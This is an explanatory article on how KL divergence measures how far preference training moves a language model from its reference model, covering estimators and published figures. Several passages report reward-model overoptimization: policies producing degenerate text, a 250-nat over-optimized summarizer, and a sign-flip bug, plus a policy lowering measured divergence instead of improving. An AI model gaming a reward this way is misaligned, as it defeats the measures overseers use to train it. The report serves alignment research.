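# How far preference training moves a language model from its base model

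## What is the divergence that preference training spends, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is the base model, which continues documents and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of example responses, often written by people. Preference training usually comes next, and adjusts the model so that its responses are rated higher by people, or by a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

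Researchers measure how far preference training moves a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a fixed earlier one. This measurement bears on how much of a chat assistant's behavior could have come from preference training and how much must have already been present in the model.

The standard procedure goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a version of GPT-2. They showed labelers four continuations of the same text and asked for the best one. They trained a reward model on these choices so that it tended to score the chosen continuation highest. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number. They then trained the language model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy generated a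 response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raised the probability of responses that scored better than expected. They repeated this for two million responses.

Later pipelines put supervised fine-tuning first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 models for two passes over human demonstrations, then optimized them against a reward model. Other methods train no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The same divergence applies to these methods.

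### The definition, and what a nat is

Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference model (the fixed model from which one measures), x for a prompt and y for a response. Then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is the average, over many responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, and ten nats to a factor of about 22,000. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability.

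Suppose the reference model opens its answer with an apology 10 percent of the time, the policy does so 50 percent of the time, and their answers are otherwise the same. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.37 nats. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people in the field call it "KL distance."

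The order of the two models affects the divergence. With the policy first, the divergence is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. It is much less sensitive to responses that the policy has stopped giving. In the toy case, the divergence from the reference is 2.30 nats for a policy that always apologizes and 0.11 nats for one that never does.

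### From tokens to whole responses

A model generates a response one token at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on what came before. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position.

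Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line reproduction of the 2019 code, gives an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". The reference model gives these tokens log probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. After one training update, the policy might give them −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The differences of −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 add up to 0.26 nats. The policy is then about 1.3 times as likely as the reference to produce this response, even though two of the three tokens have become less likely.

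An average divergence of 0.25 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 24-token response, which makes a typical response from the policy about 400 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. Over 500 tokens, the same per-token divergence adds up to 125 nats, a factor of about 10^54. If the total over 500 tokens is instead 6 nats, the average is 0.012 nats per token, a shift of about one percent in the probability of each token. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations and, on one task, aimed for 6 nats.

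A figure in nats means little without knowing whether it is per token or per response, and how long the responses were. Practical advice sometimes omits this. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, for example, recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10, in a guide whose sample settings cap responses at 32 tokens. Ten nats is about 0.31 per token over 32 tokens, but only 0.01 per token over a thousand, which is a very small divergence.

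### Why researchers speak of spending it

The vocabulary of spending comes largely from Gao and colleagues, who treat the divergence as "a resource to be spent" and write of a "KL budget". In their experiments, reinforcement learning "consumes" far more of it than best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Lambert also uses this vocabulary in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, where he explains "KL distance" as the optimization distance spent, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots win rates against "KL budget" for methods without a reward model.

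Preference training "spends" divergence in a nearly literal sense when its objective includes a penalty on divergence, since each nat subtracts a set amount from the reward. The word fits more loosely when there is no penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, and divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare how much two different training methods have optimized a policy, although it tracks progress well within a single method. Some changes to a policy add divergence without increasing the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence.

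### The penalized objective and its optimum

In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, the quantity that training maximizes is the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ],

where r is the reward model's score and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including it. It keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. And on their style tasks it was part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In code, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response while the penalty falls on each token as it comes.

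The meaning of β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's responses. They used a β of 0.1 for news summaries, so the penalty for ten nats of divergence cancels one standard deviation of reward. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, so it takes about 33 nats to cancel the same reward. These values are not comparable with a β from a paper that scales its reward differently.

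The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Lambert gives the derivation. Divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log(π/ρ) − r/β. That average equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

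Suppose a response with the apology from the earlier example gets a reward of 1 and a response without it gets 0. The optimal policy multiplies the apology's weight by exp(1/β). When β is 0.455, this factor is 9, which raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the same as the alternative's. The policy then apologizes half the time, with the divergence of 0.51 nats calculated above. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy apologizes 99.96 percent of the time, with a divergence of 2.30 nats. When β is very large, the policy stays almost the same as the reference.

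Under this solution, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities that the reference gave them, and a response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

Real training runs only approach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task where they knew the true reward function. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them according to the formula. After two million training responses, their policies earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, which means that some of the divergence in a real run does not increase reward. Longer training closed most of the gap.

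β also doesn't determine how far a run will go. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy was above the target and lowered it when the policy was below, by at most 2 percent per update. According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning training drop the penalty altogether. Researchers can still measure the divergence in those runs, but it isn't part of the objective.

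### What a reported figure depends on

The choice of reference model matters most. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, though Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Most published figures therefore leave out whatever supervised fine-tuning did. Adding the fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model would not fix this, because KL divergences do not add up along a path. The policy's divergence from the base model equals its divergence from the fine-tuned model plus the average, over the *policy's* responses, of the log ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model averages that log ratio over its own responses, so it can be larger or smaller than the average over the policy's responses.

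The term "base model" can also be misleading. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how training code handles the divergence, uses "the initial base model" as the reference in every experiment, but one of its two main models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

Some runs update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), on long reasoning training, reports that the penalty can come to dominate the objective, which shrinks the updates. The reference is therefore periodically replaced with a recent snapshot of the policy. The measured divergence then falls to zero, though the model has not changed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares starting each new round of preference training from the fine-tuned model, from the last policy, or from a blend of the last policy and that policy's own starting point. With the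 blend, divergence is measured from the start of each round, so a modest value in round four may leave out movement from the three earlier rounds.

The formula for the optimum gives one estimate of how much divergence resets can hide. If each round reaches its optimum against the same reward, i rounds with resets multiply the original reference by exp(i·r/β), the same as a single round with the coefficient cut to β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare resets with lowering β on the matching schedule. Even so, it finds that resets work better in practice. As a simplification, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the divergence adds up from round to round. Five rounds of 4 nats each would then come to (5 × 2)² = 100 nats from the original model, compared with 20 by simple addition.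 This rule fits rounds that keep pushing in the same direction, and would overstate the total for rounds that push in unrelated directions.

A policy that learns to write longer answers can increase its divergence per response while its divergence per token stays flat. The stopping rule also affects the total. The 2019 code always sampled 24 tokens, even if the model produced its end-of-text token earlier, and its totals cover all 24.

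Sampling temperature changes both models' output probabilities. It is the number that divides the network's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. On their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues applied a temperature of 0.7 to the pretrained model and used the sharpened model as the reference, so their figures exclude the change caused by sharpening. Hugging Face found in an informal test that without this scaling, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

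Other changes to sampling can make the measurement invalid. The divergence is defined as an average over the policy's own responses. If the sampler keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, or bans the end-of-text token until a minimum length, the responses no longer come from the policy's distribution, and the average log ratio can settle below zero. Hugging Face explains that because training subtracts β times the measured divergence from the reward, a negative value acts as a bonus, and it may be easier for the policy to lower the measurement than to increase the actual reward. It advises sampling from the full distribution during training.

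A published divergence figure is an average over a collection of prompts, so an average of 6 nats could mean 6 nats on every prompt, or 60 nats on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The prompts also differ between papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) takes its figures from samples drawn during training, while *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) measures the divergence at the end of training, on a held-out validation set. Training logs take little extra computation and show the whole course of a run, but they cover only the prompts used in training. When generation and training run in parallel, the logs may also rest on responses from a slightly older version of the policy, which then need reweighting. A held-out measurement avoids both problems, but it describes only prompts like those in the held-out set.

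### Estimating the divergence from samples

The sum in the definition has too many terms to compute directly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible responses of 24 tokens. Researchers instead sample responses from the policy, add up the log probabilities that each model assigns to the tokens in each response, and subtract the base model's total from the policy's. The average of these differences is the plain log-ratio estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but any response that the policy has made less likely gives a negative value. The average of a small batch can also be negative, though the true divergence never is.

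*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes the estimators that most training code now uses. Let w be the reference probability divided by the policy probability for a sampled item. The plain estimate, k1, is −log w. The second, k2, is (log w)²/2, which is never negative but has some bias. The third, k3, adds w − 1 to k1, giving (w − 1) − log w. This addition introduces no bias because w − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples, and k3 is never negative because log w never exceeds w − 1.

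Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k3 was 1.42 times. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, k3's advantage mostly disappeared, with a standard deviation 1.7 times the true value compared with 2 times for k1, and k2 was off by 25 percent on average.

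Whole responses from language models lie well beyond that range, and k3 can fail badly there. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) took a GPT-2 model that already wrote film reviews and trained it on preference pairs to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 short prompts. The plain estimate of the divergence was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one response per prompt. The k3 formula, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It fails because of rare samples, often negative reviews that are likely under the original model but not under the trained one. For these samples w is enormous, and a few of them dominate the average.

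At each position, both models produce a full distribution over the next token, but the plain estimator uses only the token that was sampled. For their own estimator, Amini and colleagues compute the exact divergence between the two distributions at each position and add up the results along the sampled response. Statisticians call this kind of step Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate stays unbiased, cannot be negative, and has provably no higher variance than the plain estimate. The extra computation is small compared with running the models. In the film-review test, this estimator also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

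Noise in the estimate is mostly not a problem when reading published figures, because a plain log-ratio average over a few hundred responses is accurate enough to tell 6 nats from 8. It matters more during training, where the estimate affects the updates. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator at various values of β, and their estimator produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

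An estimate can measure the divergence correctly and still be the wrong training signal. *A Comedy of Estimators* examines this problem for k1 and k3, both computed token by token and summed. Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which is the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. To supply it, code can either subtract the estimate from the reward, as a fixed number for each sampled response, or put the estimate into the loss function and differentiate it. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

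| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (plain log ratio) | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 (plain log ratio) | Loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

When the k1 estimate is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. The popular algorithm GRPO puts the k3 estimate in the loss. This trains stably because the gradient is that of a different divergence, the one computed at each token with the reference model as the first argument. It still did worse than k1 in the reward. At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward scored a relative 6 percent higher for Qwen on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the corresponding gains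 were 16 and 4 percent.

A stated β is weak evidence of how close a run stayed to its reference model. Two runs with the same β may have penalized different things, and one of them may have penalized nothing. The measured divergence is better evidence, provided the source also gives the reference model and the response length.

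## How much divergence have published preference-training runs reported?

Training teams monitor the divergence during a run. Lambert writes that researchers use it to compare runs, and that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Published accounts are less complete. Several give only the KL coefficient β, so the reader has to estimate from it how far the model moved.

Most of the figures below come from three projects. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained models on three versions of a style task and two summarization tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team at OpenAI, extended the method to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In 2022, Anthropic trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. The last two rows are small 2025 runs from *KL-Regularised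 Q-Learning*, which compares PPO with a new algorithm.

| Run | Reference model | Response length (tokens) | β | Nats per response | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive fiction, 2019 | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted during training | 6 (target) | 0.25* |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful fiction, 2019 | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted during training | 10 (target) | 0.42* |
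| Ziegler and colleagues, simulated labels, 2019 | Small GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | 24 | Adjusted during training | 8 (target) | 0.33* |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries, 2019 | Pretrained GPT-2 | Up to 75 | 0.1 | At least 1.2* | At least 0.02* |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, 2019 | Pretrained GPT-2 | Up to 75 | 0.03 | At least 0.6* | At least 0.01* |
| Stiennon and colleagues, main runs, 2020 | Supervised fine-tuned model | Under 48 | 0.05 | Roughly 20 at most* | Roughly 0.5 at most* |
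| Stiennon and colleagues, over-optimized policy, 2020 | Supervised fine-tuned model | Under 48 | – | 250 | About 5* |
| Anthropic, chat assistants, 2022 | Context-distilled model | – | 0.001 | Typically under 100 | – |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Reddit summaries, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuned Pythia-1B | – | 0.05 by default, varied | Plotted | – |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, dialogue, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuned Pythia-1B | – | 0.05 by default, varied | Plotted | – |

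An asterisk marks a figure calculated from other numbers the researchers give, as explained in the text below. "Plotted" means that the values appear only as points on a graph. No figure in the table was read from a graph. A dash marks an empty cell.

### Six to ten nats of style

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from the BookCorpus collection of books and had it write the next 24. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in another. The reference model was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that the team had first fine-tuned on BookCorpus. This adapted it to fiction without showing it any example answers, so it was still a plain predictor of text, apart from the sharpening to a temperature of 0.7.

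The team chose the divergence in advance, 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, and held each run there with its β controller, which followed this rule:

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 6 nats, a measured divergence of 6.6 nats raises β by 1 percent, and 7.2 or more raises it by the maximum of 2 percent. At 2 percent per update, β grows tenfold in about 117 updates. The runs covered two million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If the controller acted once per batch, it made enough updates to correct even a badly chosen starting value.

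The 6 and 10 nats are therefore chosen settings. They show how much divergence was enough for a certain result, but give little indication of how far the policy would have moved without a limit. It would have moved further, since on the version of the task with a known reward, policies that moved further kept earning more reward, though their text became less natural.

In the final test, three labelers compared continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority vote decided. The labelers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 86 percent of cases for descriptiveness and 88 percent for sentiment. These results used reward models trained on only 5,000 human comparisons. Models trained with 20,000 comparisons did about equally well.

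The samples illustrate what changed. One excerpt ends with three people walking up to a police counter where a senior constable is studying papers. The reference model continues with routine dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer. In all three samples from the sentiment model, the constable smiles at the visitors. In another excerpt, a traveler looks behind her to check that nobody is following. The reference model again writes mostly dialogue and flat statements, while the descriptiveness model has a character crouch in the moonlight with wide eyes, or draw a sword from her back. The trained models' continuations are ordinary English that the reference model could also have produced, though less often.

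Part of the divergence came from where the policy placed periods rather than from style. The labelers saw only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, truncated at that period. To match this, the team gave a fixed reward of −1 during training to any continuation without a period in that window. If the reference model placed one there half the time, a policy that always did so would diverge by 0.69 nats from this change alone.

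Collecting new labels during training made no difference on these tasks. In some runs, the team kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's text and retraining the reward model. In others, it used only comparisons of the reference model's text. Labelers split almost evenly between the results, 50 to 50 for sentiment and 48 to 52 for descriptiveness. A reward model trained only on the reference model's text was evidently still usable when the policy was 6 to 10 nats from the reference model.

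The 8-nat runs used a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and replaced the human labeler with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, training reached nearly the same reward as when the policy had direct access to the classifier. But the classifier was a poor substitute for human taste. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the classifier's scores in 77 percent of contexts.

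### What happened without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the classifier's score with no divergence penalty. In the published samples, it answers every excerpt with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this policy's output 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

The penalty keeps outputs varied and also pulls them toward texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. To test whether variety alone would be enough, the team replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses, and aimed for an entropy of 30 nats. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly".

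No divergence is reported for these samples, but a rough estimate is possible. Always producing a token that the reference model gives only chance-level probability, 1 in 50,257 for GPT-2, adds 10.8 nats to the divergence. Always producing a fixed string of 24 such tokens would give a divergence of about 260 nats. The figure for the actual string is probably somewhat lower, because a word that has just appeared twice is likely to come next.

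A programming mistake showed that a penalty for moving away from the reference model can keep text readable without keeping it acceptable. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the team reports that the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, fluently and however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

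### The summaries of 2019

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues skipped the extra training on books and started from the pretrained GPT-2, with its sampling temperature lowered to 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for Reddit posts. The model read up to 500 tokens of the text, followed by "TL;DR:", and wrote up to 75 tokens. These are the only runs in the table that measure divergence from a pretrained model with no further training, but they used a fixed β and did not target a particular divergence.

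β does imply a ceiling, though. When training begins, the policy is identical to the reference, so the penalty is zero. If training improves the penalized objective at all, the average reward must have risen by more than β times the divergence. The divergence is then smaller than the gain in reward divided by β. If a policy gained two standard deviations of reward, or 2 points on the team's scale, its divergence was below 20 nats on news, where β was 0.1, and below 67 nats on Reddit posts, where β was 0.03.

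A floor comes from the change in behavior. The trained models had become copyists. Before training, GPT-2 began 10.4 percent of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and after training it did so 77.6 percent of the time. Raising the rate of any event from q to p requires a divergence of at least

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which comes to 1.2 nats here. On Reddit posts the rate rose from 1.3 to 28.3 percent, which requires at least 0.6 nats. The true values must be higher, since the formula counts only three opening words and ignores everything else that changed. By the end, 98 percent of the sentences in the news summaries and 71 percent of those in the Reddit summaries were copies of whole sentences from the source.

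Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's for 91 percent of news articles and 96 percent of Reddit posts, and to human-written summaries for 84 percent of news articles and 96 percent of Reddit posts. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries for 60 percent of news articles and 55 percent of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers had judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source. This was a reasonable check, since the team read 30 of the trained model's summaries from each dataset and found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for each dataset before training.

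The outcome depended heavily on the starting model. The team repeated the preference training, with the same method and number of labels, from a GPT-2 that it had first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. After this run, the model copied whole sentences only 30 percent of the time on news and 6 percent on Reddit. Yet before preference training, the fine-tuned model had opened 9.4 percent of its news summaries with the article's first three words, almost the same rate as the pretrained model. The two starting models may have differed in what they wrote after those words, or the labels may have pushed them in different directions, since the team collected labels during each run.

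Collecting new labels during training helped for summarization, unlike for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the model trained this way to one trained only on early comparisons in 64 percent of cases on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news. The summarizers may have moved farther than the style models from the text on which the early reward model was trained. But the difference could also arise because summaries are harder to judge than cheerfulness, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without a measured divergence.

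### The summaries of 2020, and a policy at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the problem with the labels by training their labelers closely, answering the labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs. They first used supervised learning to fine-tune their models on Reddit posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and used the fine-tuned model as the reference. They then ran PPO for a million summaries with β set to 0.05.

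The reward in these runs was on a log-odds scale, so a difference of 1 between two summaries meant a predicted 73 percent chance that people would choose the higher-scoring one. People's preferences can therefore be used to estimate a ceiling on the divergence. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original posters' about 70 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model about twice that size. The gap is about 1.1 in log odds. Dividing it by the KL penalty coefficient, 0.05, gives a ceiling of about 23 nats, or 0.5 per token over 48 tokens.

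This estimate is loose for two reasons. The reward model's scores probably improved more than the labelers' judgments did, since training raised those scores directly, and a larger gain in reward would raise the ceiling. The labelers also judged text generated at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, while the penalty applied to the policy's full distribution. A value between 10 and 60 nats would be compatible with the published numbers.

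Some of that divergence reflects length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries within the permitted range. Correcting for length lowers the preference for the larger policy by about 5 percentage points, to 65 percent. Length explains about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Labelers also rated the summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and coverage improved most. They gave the highest overall score, 7, to 45 percent of the trained policy's summaries, 20 percent of the supervised model's and 23 percent of the posters' own.

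Stiennon and colleagues tested larger distances by training several policies, each with a different β, against an earlier reward model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's ratings fell while the reward model predicted that they would rise, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of what people preferred.

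The samples the team published from this series come from a policy 250 nats away from the supervised model. That is about 5.2 nats per token over 48 tokens, so a typical token is about 180 times more likely under the policy than under the supervised model. Nearly every summary follows one template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise offer, this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life "thoghtwise", and the writer wants to change it and adds "pls halp".

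The team judged that these summaries, though long and of low quality, "still reflect the rough gist of the post". Most of them do. The summary of a complaint about a landlord who will not repair a fridge is still about a landlord and a fridge, and the summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who would like to take up gymnastics keeps his age and his interest. But at least one summary loses the gist. The poster had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement was watching Netflix all day. In the policy's summary, an employee keeps postponing a replacement for personal reasons.

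By contrast, the unpenalized policy of 2019 produced text that had nothing to do with its prompt. Its reward came from a sentiment classifier, which gave no credit for following on from the excerpt. The summarization reward model did respond to content. It scored a post's own title above a random title in at least 97 percent of cases, and it usually gave a summary a lower score when the roles of the people involved were swapped. The summarization policy had moved so far that neither the penalty nor its earlier training kept its language normal, but it seems to have kept the behavior that was still rewarded.

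### A chat assistant with almost no penalty

Of the models in the table, Anthropic's 2022 assistants are the closest to a modern chat model. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic used these choices to train policies at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The penalty coefficient was only 0.001. The researchers noted that the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, and that the penalty probably had very little influence for most of training and might have been unnecessary.

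At 100 nats the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward. When two replies differ by 0.1 on this reward scale, people choose the higher-scoring one 52.5 percent of the time. Almost any improvement in the replies would therefore raise the reward by more than the penalty lowers it.

Unlike the 2019 targets, this figure shows roughly how far PPO moved the model with almost no penalty for diverging from the reference. The divergence was limited by PPO's restriction on the size of each update and by the number of updates the researchers ran. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence keeps growing with the number of steps, so a longer run would presumably have exceeded 100 nats.

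The number is an upper figure for typical runs, and no value is given for any particular run. The response length is also missing, so the divergence per token can't be calculated. The number is an average over the prompts used in training, about 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate human requests.

The assistants also started from an unusual reference model, which had been context-distilled instead of going through the usual supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Context distillation had trained it to behave without a prompt as the original language model behaves after a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues.

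### Two small runs from 2025

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports experiments on the same kinds of task at a smaller scale. The authors started with versions of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that others had already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries or Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained these with PPO and with their own algorithm, KLQ, which learns to predict the value of each next token and derives the policy from those predictions. They repeated the training with different penalty coefficients and plotted final reward against final divergence.

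The two algorithms show about the same trade-off on both datasets, but the points are too scattered for a finer comparison. The reward does not rise steadily with divergence, which the authors attribute to noise in training.

Even so, when another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared replies from the two kinds of policy, it preferred KLQ's at every penalty coefficient. Each pair of replies was shown in both orders, but the test used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. If the advantage is real, two policies can match in reward and divergence and still differ in quality.

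Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four GPUs. Stiennon and colleagues used 13 times as many responses, and Ziegler and colleagues used 27 times as many. Because divergence accumulates over a run, the final values from these short runs may not reliably predict those from longer runs at the same β.

### The usual range

The stated figures range from 6 nats per response to somewhere below 100, excluding the policy that Stiennon and colleagues over-optimized on purpose. The figures at the low end are low because the responses were short. The three runs with both a stated divergence and a fixed response length diverged by 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token, and the estimated ceiling for the 2020 summaries is not far above that range. In 2025, Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats for their film-review model, which is also at the low end, as is the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging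 Face recommends.

A few nats to a few dozen is a reasonable summary of the divergence reported for short texts, though chat replies may reach higher. This range is based on only a handful of runs. Two of the three values stated for style are for one 774-million-parameter model, and researchers chose both values in advance. The only figure stated for a general chat assistant is an approximate upper limit from 2022. The range may not apply to current assistants, because larger models, longer replies and repeated rounds of training could each change it substantially.

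### The distance from the pretrained model

Most of the runs above measure divergence from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so their figures don't give the assistant's distance from its base model.

Researchers have measured part of the divergence between fine-tuned models and their base models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares the pretrained LLaMA-3-8B with versions fine-tuned on different datasets. It computes the KL divergence only for the first token of the answer, after rescaling the probabilities of a small set of candidate tokens. This suits the paper's aim of explaining why some of the models answer questions better than others, but it can't be used to estimate the total divergence over a whole response, because later tokens may have changed much more or much less than the first.

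*Features as Rewards* (2026) goes further and compares full next-token distributions throughout a response. Its policy learned from rewards based on a model's internal features, not from preferences, but the same method would work for preference training. The paper computes divergence on text from both the base model and the trained policy, with the model that generated the text as the first argument. It then averages separately over tokens in supported and unsupported entities, which are the names and other specifics in a factual answer, so the averages leave out the rest of the text.

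There is also mixed evidence on how each training stage changed a model's behavior. Stiennon and colleagues measured the percentage of adjacent word pairs in each summary that also appeared in the post it summarized. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, this overlap was 61.4 percent after pretraining, 48.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 46.0 percent after preference training. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it fell from 66.7 to 49.0 percent and then rose to 53.3 percent. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning made a larger change than preference training at both sizes.

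*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports contrary evidence from one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, which went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. On 200 questions, the average entropy per token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 1.175 for the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. The paper attributes a 34 percent reduction to DPO, but that figure compares the final model with the base model and so includes both stages. DPO alone lowered the entropy by 26 percent and accounted for about 70 percent of the total decline.

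Entropy is a poor stand-in for divergence, however. Suppose a model chooses one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and training swaps those probabilities. The entropy stays the same, but the divergence for that token is 1.76 nats. Supervised fine-tuning could replace many of a model's habits in this way while barely changing its entropy.

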